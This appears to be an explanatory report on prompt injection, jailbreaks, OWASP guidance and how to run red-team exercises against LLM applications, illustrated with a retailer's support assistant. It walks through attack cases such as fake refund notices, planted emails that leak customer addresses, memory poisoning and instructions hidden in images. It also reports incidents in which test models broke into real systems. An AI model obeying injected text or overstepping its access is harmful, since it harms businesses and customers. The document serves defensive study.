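# Red Teaming and OWASP Guidance for Securing Deployed AI Applications

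## How applications built on language models work and how they are attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. An LLM application is software that connects such a model to instructions, data, tools and users. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding helpers and systems that sort job applicants' CVs. Organisations that deploy these applications commonly secure them in two ways. They have people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses, which is called red teaming, and they work through the risk lists, test guides and standards of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Much of the thinking behind both practices comes from conventional software and only partly applies to LLM applications, because a language model has no firm boundary between the instructions it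 should follow and the material it should only process.

### The parts of an application

One example is a retailer's support assistant that answers customers in a chat window, reads email sent to the support address, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The retailer rents access to the model from a supplier rather than training its own, and its programmers wrote nearly everything around the model.

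Suppose a customer tells a retailer's chat assistant that a kettle arrived broken. The message goes first to the retailer's program, which checks who has logged in and then assembles a long text for the model, of which the customer sees only the chat. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, refund within thirty days of delivery, and pass anything over £100 to a colleague. Below that, the program adds descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and a few passages from the returns policy that it found by searching the retailer's documents. Engineers call this last step retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the assistant has a memory, the program also adds notes from the customer's earlier chats. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process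 at one time.

The model then produces text, which can include a reply to the customer and may also include a tool call. A tool call is a line in an agreed format that names a function, such as the order lookup, and fills in the details it needs, such as the order number. The model cannot look anything up by itself, so the retailer's program recognises the line, queries the order database, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This time the output may be a call to the refund function. An agent is an application that repeats this loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools, often over many steps.

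Most of the system is ordinary software, including the part that moves the money. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, defines an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes the monitoring and the human operators, because the danger of a given piece of text depends on what surrounds the model. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

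### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is an earlier version of this problem. A web shop's search box uses what a visitor types to build a command in SQL, the language of most databases. If the program pastes the visitor's words directly into the command, a visitor who types fragments of SQL can change what the command does, and perhaps read the whole customer table. Attackers have used SQL injection for nearly thirty years, but parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the visitor's words belong, and sends the words separately. The database never interprets those words as part of the command, even if they look exactly like SQL.

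The support assistant also builds its prompt by joining pieces of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection to developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as though a robust boundary separated the two. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Prompts have no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised SQL query, which keeps data separate from instructions.

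The assembled text includes both the retailer's instructions and a stranger's email. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. At this step, the word "refund" gets the same numbers whether it came from the instructions or the email. Every token then passes through the same attention mechanism, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The model uses the combined information to compute a probability for each possible next token, including the tokens that would spell out a refund call.

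Suppliers try to restore a boundary by wrapping each part of the context in tags that mark its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well this works. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested it on text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. In three of the models, this text registered as user text at 79 to 88 per cent, so its style largely overrode its tag in the model's internal activity.

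Better training might narrow that gap. Whether it could ever close it is a separate question, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot be guaranteed to. Part of the argument is short enough to give here. Take some internal representation and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the best possible guesser errs at a rate of

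P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical spreads of representations to 1 when the two spreads do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong one time in a hundred. It is never wrong only if the overlap is nil.

The strength of this result depends on the overlap between instructions and emails. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, because both use the same vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that it also exists in the richer representations deeper in the model, which already reflect the surrounding tags. The result arguably depends heavily on this assumption, though measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that it holds for current models. The theorem also concerns guarantees and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. It does not apply to designs in which something outside the model decides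 whether an action may go ahead, such as a refund limit in the retailer's payment code.

Researchers keep trying to build the separation between instructions and data into models. LLMON trains models on text in typed, labelled blocks, where an instruction takes effect only if an explicit call refers to it. This is closer to a parameterised query than role tags are, but the model learns the convention from examples and so follows it only probabilistically. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an attacker can run an automated search for cases where a probabilistic separation fails.

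Unlike a SQL database, a support assistant also has to act on requests contained in the data it receives. The message "please refund my kettle" is data from a stranger, but it is also a request the retailer wants handled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, argues more generally that agents often should follow new instructions they encounter, so even perfectly separating instructions from data would not determine which instructions are safe to follow. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules in the software around it.

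David C reaches much the same conclusion using an old idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the article calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". It therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and damage of an attack, and keeping LLMs out of jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A full fix may never come, according to the article, so nobody designing a refund system today should count on one.

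### Two injections and a jailbreak

In one direct injection against the support assistant, a customer whose thirty-day refund period has ended writes a complaint containing a fake notice from the retailer's management that relaxes the refund rules. If the model's output follows the notice instead of the system prompt, and the retailer's program runs the resulting refund call without checking it, the customer receives money the retailer never meant to pay.

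An attacker can carry out an indirect injection without opening the chat. For example, they might send the support address an email that looks like a question about delivery times but also contains instructions that a human reader would miss. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* explains that an input can affect a model even if people can't see it. When an employee later asks the assistant to deal with the overnight mail, the program pastes the email into the context, in the same stream of text as the employee's request. The assistant may then look up another customer's order and include that person's address in its reply to the attacker, and the employee may not notice.

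*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described this second kind of attack in February 2023 and demonstrated it against real products, including the chat feature of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Until then, people had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing into the model. Germany's federal office for information security makes the same distinction in *Generative AI Models* (2024), where it says the manipulation comes through unchecked third-party sources and not from the user.

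The difference matters because it determines whose privileges the attacker can use. A customer in the chat has logged in under their own account, and ordinary software can limit that session to their own orders. But the assistant reads the email in a session with an employee's privileges. David C relays a rule from a social media exchange that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that followed this rule could not access refunds or other people's orders while it handled mail from strangers.

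An injection can persist across conversations if the application stores it in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks, including one in which instructions planted in a document or website got into the stored memories of OpenAI's ChatGPT app for the Mac. The user had to encounter the planted text only once for the app to send their subsequent conversations to the attacker's server.

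A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. For example, a user might coax the support assistant into writing instructions for making a weapon. That would embarrass the retailer, but it wouldn't move any money or leak customer data. The improper refund does move money, but no supplier trains its models to refuse refund calls. These calls are normally legitimate, and this one is wrong only because of who asked for it and what the retailer's policy allows.

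The terms are not used consistently, and the categories overlap. Natanzi and Tang define prompt injection as getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions, and they allow that a jailbreak can be a type of injection or the goal of one. OWASP's definition is looser. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the definition in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which would include most jailbreaks. For the retailer, it is probably more useful to consider who can defend against each attack, since resistance to jailbreaks comes largely from the supplier's training, but only the retailer can decide what the refund function will accept.

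### Why the same attack fails and then works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same email can therefore produce a harmless summary in one run and a leaked address in another. Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which removes much of the randomness, but the context still changes between runs, for example when an earlier message is different or the search finds another passage of the returns policy. Attackers can also change their wording, which can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out private data. The success rate was 2 per cent among the attempts whose planted text the model least confused with text from a trusted role, and 70 per cent among those it confused most.

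Conventional security tests mostly have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a system grants access. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* contrasts conventional systems with AI systems, which lie on a "spectrum of compliance", so the tester has to find where on that spectrum the model breaks and under what conditions.

Suppose a particular email succeeds against the support assistant 2 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing only failures, and may well mark the assistant as having passed. An attacker who sends the same email 150 times has roughly a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are far too few to distinguish a 2 per cent success rate from zero, and the test result holds only for the model version, system prompt and tools in place that day.

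None of this applies to the ordinary software in the application. If the payment code is supposed to reject every refund above £100 that lacks a colleague's approval, a tester can check that with a conventional software test and get a yes or no answer, whatever the model produces.

### OWASP

OWASP stands for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (older documents have "Web" for "Worldwide"). It is a foundation, not a regulator, so its publications have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells red-teaming software. Its best-known publication is a Top 10 of security risks in web applications. That list is based on the assumption that a database can distinguish commands from values and a browser can distinguish markup from text, but a language model cannot reliably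 make this kind of distinction. OWASP began a separate list for LLM applications in 2023. Version 1.0 is dated 1 August 2023 in the revision history of a later edition (OWASP, 2024), and the current edition came out in August 2026.

Volunteers write the guidance, and many of them work in the security industry. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributions to the latest LLM list and says the project behind it has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, is also chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Companies also pay to sponsor the project. F5 and WitnessAI became gold sponsors in September 2026, and Evoke Security and Mondoo became silver sponsors. The announcement also includes praise from Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that contributed to the list. Some of the firms that fund or help write the guidance therefore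 sell remedies for the risks it describes. The guidance can still be right, and anyone can read it for free and check the reasoning, but a retailer that uses the list to decide where its security budget goes should know who helped write it.

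## What red teaming means and how it differs from other tests

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, from an adversary's point of view, to find out how it fails. Soldiers, network-security testers and AI companies have each changed the meaning of the term, so two firms that sell "AI red teaming" may do different work. If both were hired to test the retailer's support assistant, one might spend a week trying to get a refund paid to the wrong person, while the other might send the assistant ten thousand stock prompts and count the offensive replies.

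### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation used the same colours in simulations for the US government, with red standing for the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

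Military red teams also took on the job of arguing against their own side's plans, which doesn't require breaking into anything. Israeli intelligence set up a unit for this job after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. The US Department of Defense created formal red teams after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its training centre at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan.

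Computer security mostly adopted the first job. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now includes red-team exercises in its catalogue of security controls to simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise an organisation's systems. A red team might trick an employee by email, walk into an office or move through the network.

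When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to date. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times. By DEF CON 2024, the term had become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing", according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Most attendees with a security background still took it to mean breaking into networks.

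### The definitions in use

Biden's 2023 order defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. These flaws could include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential for misuse. NIST had to help turn this definition into guidance and asked for public comments. Feffer and colleagues analysed the responses and found that even companies with red-teaming experience wanted a clearer definition. NIST's older definition, in its catalogue of security controls, is much narrower and covers only attempts to compromise systems.

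Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, defines red teaming in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) as attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. That suits a regulator concerned with what people encounter online, but it would not cover an improper refund. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on the company's own exercises, describes red teaming as emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems. This definition goes beyond safety benchmarks for models and would include the refund.

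OWASP defines red teaming in several ways. The broadest definition, in the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), covers gaps in user safety, operator security, the trust of users and partners, and performance. OWASP's web page on AI red teaming defines it more specifically as finding out whether an attacker can make a system break the rules set for it. The newest document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), covers security, safety and robustness.

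Suppose the support assistant invents a returns policy and tells it to an honest customer. The 2025 guide would count this as a red-team finding, because it includes false statements by the model among the risks to test. The web page's definition probably wouldn't, since nobody attacked the assistant. A third document, OWASP's *AI security testing*, would put the error under performance validation, which checks whether a model does its intended job. So the definitions disagree about whether red teaming requires an attacker, as well as about whether its target is a model or a whole application.

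They also differ on how much the defenders should know. A traditional red-team exercise is often unannounced, because part of its purpose is to see whether the defenders notice. The blog post *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* points out that a controlled exercise run with the developers, as in the 2023 order, is closer to a penetration test.

Practitioners are no more consistent. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that test other companies' systems described red teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk-management expert described it as testing in advance to prevent harmful output. A security researcher interviewed for HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers* limits the term to attacks on real applications with AI features. The researcher explicitly excludes testing whether a standalone model follows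 ethical rules, which is close to Ofcom's definition of red teaming.

### Security and safety, model and application

Security red teaming looks for ways an attacker could misuse a system, such as the planted email that makes the support assistant disclose another customer's address. Safety red teaming looks for ways the system could harm users or other people even when nobody is attacking it. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use.

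To find that second failure, a tester has to behave like an ordinary customer, perhaps a confused or impatient one. The exercise is still adversarial because the tester is trying to make the assistant fail. Many safety tests also include hostile users. Ofcom lists both how easily a normal user can reach harmful content and how easily a bad actor can.

The two kinds of work need different expertise. OWASP suggests that specialists in responsible AI may handle bias and toxic output, while security specialists handle problems such as backdoors and attempts to bypass controls. It can also be harder to agree on what counts as a safety failure than a security failure. Feffer and colleagues separate "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which people agree are unacceptable in any context, from "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, which people define differently. Of the 104 research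 papers they surveyed, 69 covered only dissentive risks and 19 only consentive ones. The retailer can easily tell whether a refund went to the wrong account. The kettle advice is harder to judge if the assistant added a warning, so the testers need to agree on a criterion before they start.

Testing a model is also different from testing an application. A supplier can check whether its model will write instructions for a weapon, but it can't check the retailer's system prompt, returns documents or refund function. OWASP recommends testing the application by sending attacks through its own interface, so that its filters are included, and using the same prompts, tools and permissions as in production.

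Results from one level don't carry over to the other, because a model that resists jailbreaks may still produce an improper refund call. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues warn in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that companies building on other people's models may skip their own tests because they trust the model to be safe enough. A supplier's assurance that it has red-teamed its model is useful, but it is very little evidence that an application built on that model will handle refunds properly.

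### Penetration tests, benchmarks, scans, bounties and audits

The table applies red teaming and five related practices to the support assistant.

| Practice | Question | Who asks it | What counts as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | How could someone with a particular aim make the assistant fail? | A team playing the adversary with the retailer's permission | A demonstrated failure, with the steps that led to it |
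| Penetration test | Which weaknesses in an agreed part of the system can a tester exploit? | Security testers, usually with the defenders' knowledge | A list of exploitable weaknesses |
| Benchmark test | How does the model score on the same prompts as other models? | Model developers, researchers and buyers | A score |
| Automated scan | Do any of the attacks in a tool's library work here? | The retailer's engineers or a contractor | A list of apparent successes for someone to check |
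| Bug bounty | Has anyone outside found a flaw worth paying for? | The retailer, through an open offer of rewards | A report that the retailer can reproduce and accepts |
| Audit | Does the retailer do what a law, a standard or its own policy requires? | A reviewer independent of the people under review | A judgement on each requirement, with supporting records |

Penetration testing is the test closest to red teaming, and many firms sell the two together. They differ mainly in where the testers start. A penetration tester might start with the refund function and look for every way to abuse it. A red team might start with only an aim, such as getting £500 out of the retailer, and find that the easiest route is to email an employee rather than use the refund function.

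Unlike red teaming, a benchmark can compare models fairly, because it gives every model the same prompts. An early version of a safety benchmark from the industry group ML Commons used more than 43,000 prompts across 13 categories of harm. Red teamers adapt their attacks to the target, which makes the results of two exercises difficult to compare, as Ofcom acknowledges. But adapting the attacks does seem to help. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises on models including GPT-4 and Claude, and in every one the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

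An automated scan also uses prepared material, but it is meant to find vulnerabilities in one system, so its attack library can change whenever someone discovers a new attack. Bug bounties leave the choice of target largely to outsiders. The retailer may get many reports about its chat window and none about its email intake, which could mean either that the intake is secure or that nobody tested it.

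Audits differ from all of these because an auditor need not attack anything. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers who warn that people may share less information about vulnerabilities if they treat red teaming as an audit. An engineer who expects to be graded has a reason to keep quiet about an old bug in the refund function, even though a red team would want to hear about it first. An auditor can still check whether the retailer fixed the problems its last red team found.

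### Four hard cases

The retailer's engineers send the same 500 known attacks to the assistant each night. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes red teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial, from benchmarks, which use fixed inputs. By that standard, the nightly run is not red teaming, because nobody adapts the attacks to the assistant's responses. It is closer to a regression test, a routine check that software that worked before still works. Some of OWASP's guidance treats automated attack sets as part of red teaming, but the procedure also calls for people to tailor the attacks to the application, and most of the red teaming probably happens in that creative step.

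The nightly run is still useful because it can catch a model update that reopens an old vulnerability. Its prompts may well come from an earlier red-team exercise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative tests.

Kennedy and colleagues propose that public bodies and AI companies run red-teaming exercises open to ordinary people, and they describe three from late 2024. The first, held with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. In the second, testers chosen from the first exercise's 30 highest scorers attacked office software that four owners had submitted. The third, held with a Singapore government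 agency, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

These contests are red teaming, even when participants win only a spoiler, because the owners gave permission and participants could change tactics as they went. The argument for involving the public is that a company's own team may lack the range of languages and experience to recognise every harm, and that small companies may have no team. That seems right, although several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped run all three events. However, Feffer and colleagues found that participants with little time tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, so more complex ones could go untested. Rewarding participants for the number of failures they find probably strengthens that tendency.

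An AI system can red-team another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows the attackers to be automated agents, and there is no good reason to exclude them. If the retailer sets up a model to pursue an improper refund, and the model changes its approach after each refusal, it is doing what a human red teamer would do. In the 2024 survey, 42 of the 104 papers combined brute-force testing with AI, commonly by having models write attacks or look for errors in other models' output.

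The harder part is recognising when an attack has succeeded. Some early systems relied on a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue. If an attacking model got the support assistant to reveal a home address, such a classifier would miss it. Someone still has to decide what the attack is meant to achieve and check whether the scoring can detect it.

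Before the retailer builds anything, its directors ask two colleagues to argue that the assistant should not issue refunds at all. Someone trained in red teaming at the US Army's Fort Leavenworth would recognise this as red teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to efforts to uncover problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system", which includes the board's exercise. But the exercise can't show whether a planted email would work, because there is no application to attack yet. The directors can fairly call it red teaming of the plan, provided nobody later counts it as a test of the assistant.

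### How far the term should stretch

Majumdar and colleagues think the board's exercise should be central to red teaming. They object that AI companies build something first and only then look for flaws in the model, although red teaming began as a way to question a proposal before anyone committed to it. They propose working at two levels. "Micro-level" red teaming would continue to probe the model, while "macro-level" red teaming would examine the whole system and the people around it through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

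At inception, the retailer's red team would ask whether the job needs AI at all and what the assistant must never be able to do. During design, it would consider how people might come to rely too much on the assistant and whether the planned human oversight could work in practice. At the data stage, it would examine the returns documents and who can alter them. During development and deployment, it would also review outside software libraries and the procedure for undoing a bad update. In maintenance, it would check whether staff have begun to ignore alerts because so many are false, and at retirement it would ask what happens to customers' conversations in old backups. Findings about the model would inform the review of the wider system, and vice versa. For example, a new trick against the model might lead the retailer to reconsider whether the assistant should have the refund tool.

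The historical part of this argument is weak, because a word can usefully change its meaning when it moves to a new field. The practical part is stronger, because some failures begin with decisions that a team testing the finished model will never see, and leaving out a refund tool is easier than defending one. However, the paper reports no trial comparing its framework with ordinary testing. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems with probabilistic behaviour, that their proposal requires organisational change, and that tools to trace risks across a whole system still need developing.

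The opposing worry is that if red teaming covers all seven stages, the term no longer distinguishes it from other work. Checking backups and reviewing alerts is sensible, but security and compliance departments already do both under other names. The paper itself calls red teaming a small part of a more complete set of tools, which is hard to reconcile with extending it from the first planning meeting to the deletion of the last backup.

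Feffer and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2024, when governments and companies were presenting red teaming as an answer to nearly every concern about generative AI. All six exercises they examined had found problematic behaviour, yet none led to the model being withheld. Only half had published examples, and it was often hard to tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. The researchers accepted red teaming as a "big-tent idea" but concluded that offering it as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

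Some of that criticism is out of date. The executive order is no longer in force, and OWASP has since published the kind of detailed procedures the researchers said were missing. But the term is still vague, and in January 2026 *Comparison requires valid measurement* described its usual sense as overly broad. This vagueness can mislead buyers. A retailer might pay for a red team and get only a run of stock prompts, or its directors might read about a "red-team review" of the plan and assume that somebody had attacked the refund function.

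The best remedy is probably to specify the work in writing, so that it matters much less what the supplier calls it. The 2024 paper lists questions for this purpose, such as which version of the system the team will attack, which threats it will consider, how much risk is acceptable and who must fix what it finds. OWASP likewise advises everyone involved to agree on scope and objectives first. The retailer's contract could say that the team will test the current assistant with its production permissions, that the attacker can only send email, and that an attack succeeds if it causes a payment or discloses customer data.

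## How a red-team exercise is carried out

On 20 October 2026 OWASP published Version 1.0 of its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which describes an exercise in eight phases, from planning to remediation. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* of January 2025 mainly covered where testers should look, and divided the work into four areas: the model, its implementation (the system prompt, filters and document search around it), the infrastructure, and behaviour at run time, when people and other software act on the output.

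OWASP described the 2025 guide as an introductory primer. Its checklists contain more than 200 tasks, with little explanation of how to do them. A retailer that rents its model cannot do some of these tasks, such as monitoring the power consumption of the machines that run it. The guide included a sequence of activities, from setting the scope to retesting after repairs, but gave each only a line. The manual builds its whole method on such a sequence. It also gives a separate phase to persistence, an attack's ability to outlast the conversation it began in, whereas the guide only listed attacks on an agent's memory in a checklist. The guide's four areas are still useful for checking that the test plan covers the whole system.

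NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarised the phases when the draft opened for public comment in July. For the retailer's support assistant, the phases might run as follows.

| Phase | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | The directors' worries about refunds and customer data | A signed scope, objectives and rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | The scope, test accounts and any documents the retailer shares | A description of how the assistant behaves and what it runs on |
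| Surface mapping | That description | A map of entrances, tools and privileges, with a ranked list of attacks to try |
| Exploitation | The ranked list | A record of every attempt, including failures |
| Persistence and escalation | Attacks that worked at least once | Evidence of effects that last or spread |
| Impact | All confirmed attacks | A severity for each, based on the harm it caused in the test |
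| Evaluation and reporting | The records and severities | A report with findings and success rates |
| Remediation | The findings | Repairs, alerts and repeat tests |

### Planning and the rules of engagement

Planning turns a general worry into something a team can test, as in the retailer's contract, which limited the attacker to email. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, recommends choosing the harm first and then working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. The team explains that this approach is more likely to produce findings connected to real risks than starting from a clever attack.

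The retailer also has to decide how much to tell the testers. A team with no inside information works as an outside attacker would, but it may spend days guessing at something an engineer could explain in an hour. For applications deeply tied into business processes, OWASP's 2025 guide suggests sharing some information or assuming that an attacker already has some access.

A common mistake in planning is to buy a test of the model when the main risk comes from its tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), a summary of OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor, warns about vendors who examine the model's output but ignore its tool calls.

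The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) goes into more detail about managing an exercise. Five of its 15 steps come before anyone designs an attack, including deciding to launch a red team, finding a budget for it and confirming how urgent problems will reach managers. The guide also assigns roles to the people who plan and conduct the attacks, experts on the AI system and the manager responsible for that system. It covers exercises before and after release. A company that has never commissioned a red team may find this guide more useful than OWASP's manual at first, although none of the 15 steps is devoted to persistence.

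Rules of engagement are a written agreement on what the testers may do, which tools they may use and when they must stop. OWASP recommends that the rules also cover data handling, emergency procedures and a way to undo changes. The retailer's rules might limit the attacks to invented customers, require the team to stop and phone a named manager if a real customer's record appears, and set a date for deleting the logs. The team also needs permission from anyone else whose systems the attacks will touch, probably including the model supplier and the payment company, because they can't otherwise tell the test from a real attack.

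Testing an agent can cause the same harm the test is meant to prevent, because a refund a tester obtains by deception still costs the retailer money. The team needs the assistant's real prompts, tools and permissions, but it can connect them to a copy of the retailer's systems with a database of invented orders, a payment service in test mode and a mail server that captures every outgoing message.

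The barriers around the test copy have to work regardless of what the model does. For example, a network rule should block access to the live payment service, because an attack could override an instruction in the system prompt.

Such barriers can fail, as they did in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. These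 tests measured the models' hacking ability, not the security of a deployed application, so they don't indicate how often a shop's assistant might do something similar. They do show that a test environment can have access to systems its operators didn't intend, so the retailer's engineers should try to reach the live systems from the copy before the first attack.

### Reconnaissance and mapping

Testers begin reconnaissance by using the assistant as a customer would. They ask about returns, send an order number with a digit missing, and note what the assistant refuses to do and how it words the refusal. According to NeuralTrust, refusals can reveal which family of models a system uses. The team can then choose attacks that have worked on that family before.

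OWASP's 2025 guide even suggests finding out how many layers the model has, which is probably a waste of time when the retailer only rents the model. Trusting the retailer's diagram of the system is a more serious mistake. If an engineer last month added a tool for searching old emails, the diagram may not show it, and the team may never test it.

In the mapping phase, the team records every route by which text or files can reach the model and every action the model's output can trigger. The routes include email, attachments, the returns documents and the assistant's memory. They also include the notes customers type for the delivery driver, which enter the context whenever the assistant looks up an order.

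These delivery notes are easy to overlook because they sit in the retailer's database and look like trusted data. The contract covers only an attacker who can send email, so the team would need the retailer's agreement before testing the notes. A typical mistake is to map only the places where someone can type to the assistant directly, in which case the team won't know it needs to ask for that agreement.

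The map also marks trust boundaries, such as the point where an application with an employee's privileges reads a stranger's email. The team then develops a test plan by comparing the map with published catalogues of threats, including OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, which covers attack techniques against AI systems.

Microsoft's team describes each threat in five parts, which would also work for the entries in this plan. For one possible attack on the retailer, they would be:

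- **System:** the support assistant, with its email intake and order lookup.
- **Actor:** a stranger with an email account.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the tactic is the general stage of the attack, in this case getting instructions into the context. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the procedure is the set of steps another tester would need to reproduce it.
- **Weakness:** the assistant reads outside mail with an employee's access to orders.
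- **Impact:** the stranger learns a customer's address.

The actor doesn't have to be hostile, so the same form can describe a customer who receives dangerous advice about a cracked kettle. Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps when making repairs, because a filter that blocks one technique leaves the weakness in place.

The weakness may have nothing to do with AI. In one of the Microsoft paper's five case studies, the team examined a generative AI application for processing videos that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal addresses outsiders can't normally reach. This flaw, known as server-side request forgery, could have given the attacker access to internal resources and greater privileges. If customers email photographs to the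 retailer, its map should include the software that opens them.

### Exploitation, by hand and by machine

In the exploitation phase, the team tries the attacks on its list. NeuralTrust's summary includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, poisoning of training data or of the documents an application searches, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. The retailer's team would probably start with planted emails. It could leave out the poisoning of training data, since the supplier controls how the model is trained.

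Researchers sometimes use a model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output, to search for inputs that break the model. This usually requires access to the model's internals. Microsoft's team found that simpler methods, such as rewording a request by hand, often work just as well, and that real attackers tend to prefer them.

Another of the team's case studies involved a model that accepts images and text. The model refused harmful requests that the testers typed, but it produced the harmful content when they put the instructions in an image. Its safeguards were evidently weaker for images than for text. The retailer's testers should therefore try their attacks in attached images as well as in the body of an email, even if every text version has failed.

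When an attack fails, a tester changes something and tries again, and may spread the next attempt over several messages. OWASP advises labelling each turn so that the record shows how a multi-message attack developed. It also advises repeating every attempt, and its example treats a system as potentially vulnerable even if a prompt succeeds after 15 attempts. The record of each attempt should include the model version, the full context and any tool calls, most of which a screenshot of the assistant's reply would omit.

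A common mistake in this phase is to run only a stock library of jailbreaks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that test prompts have to fit the application's subject. In its example of a banking chatbot, prompts unrelated to banking can produce a misleading success rate.

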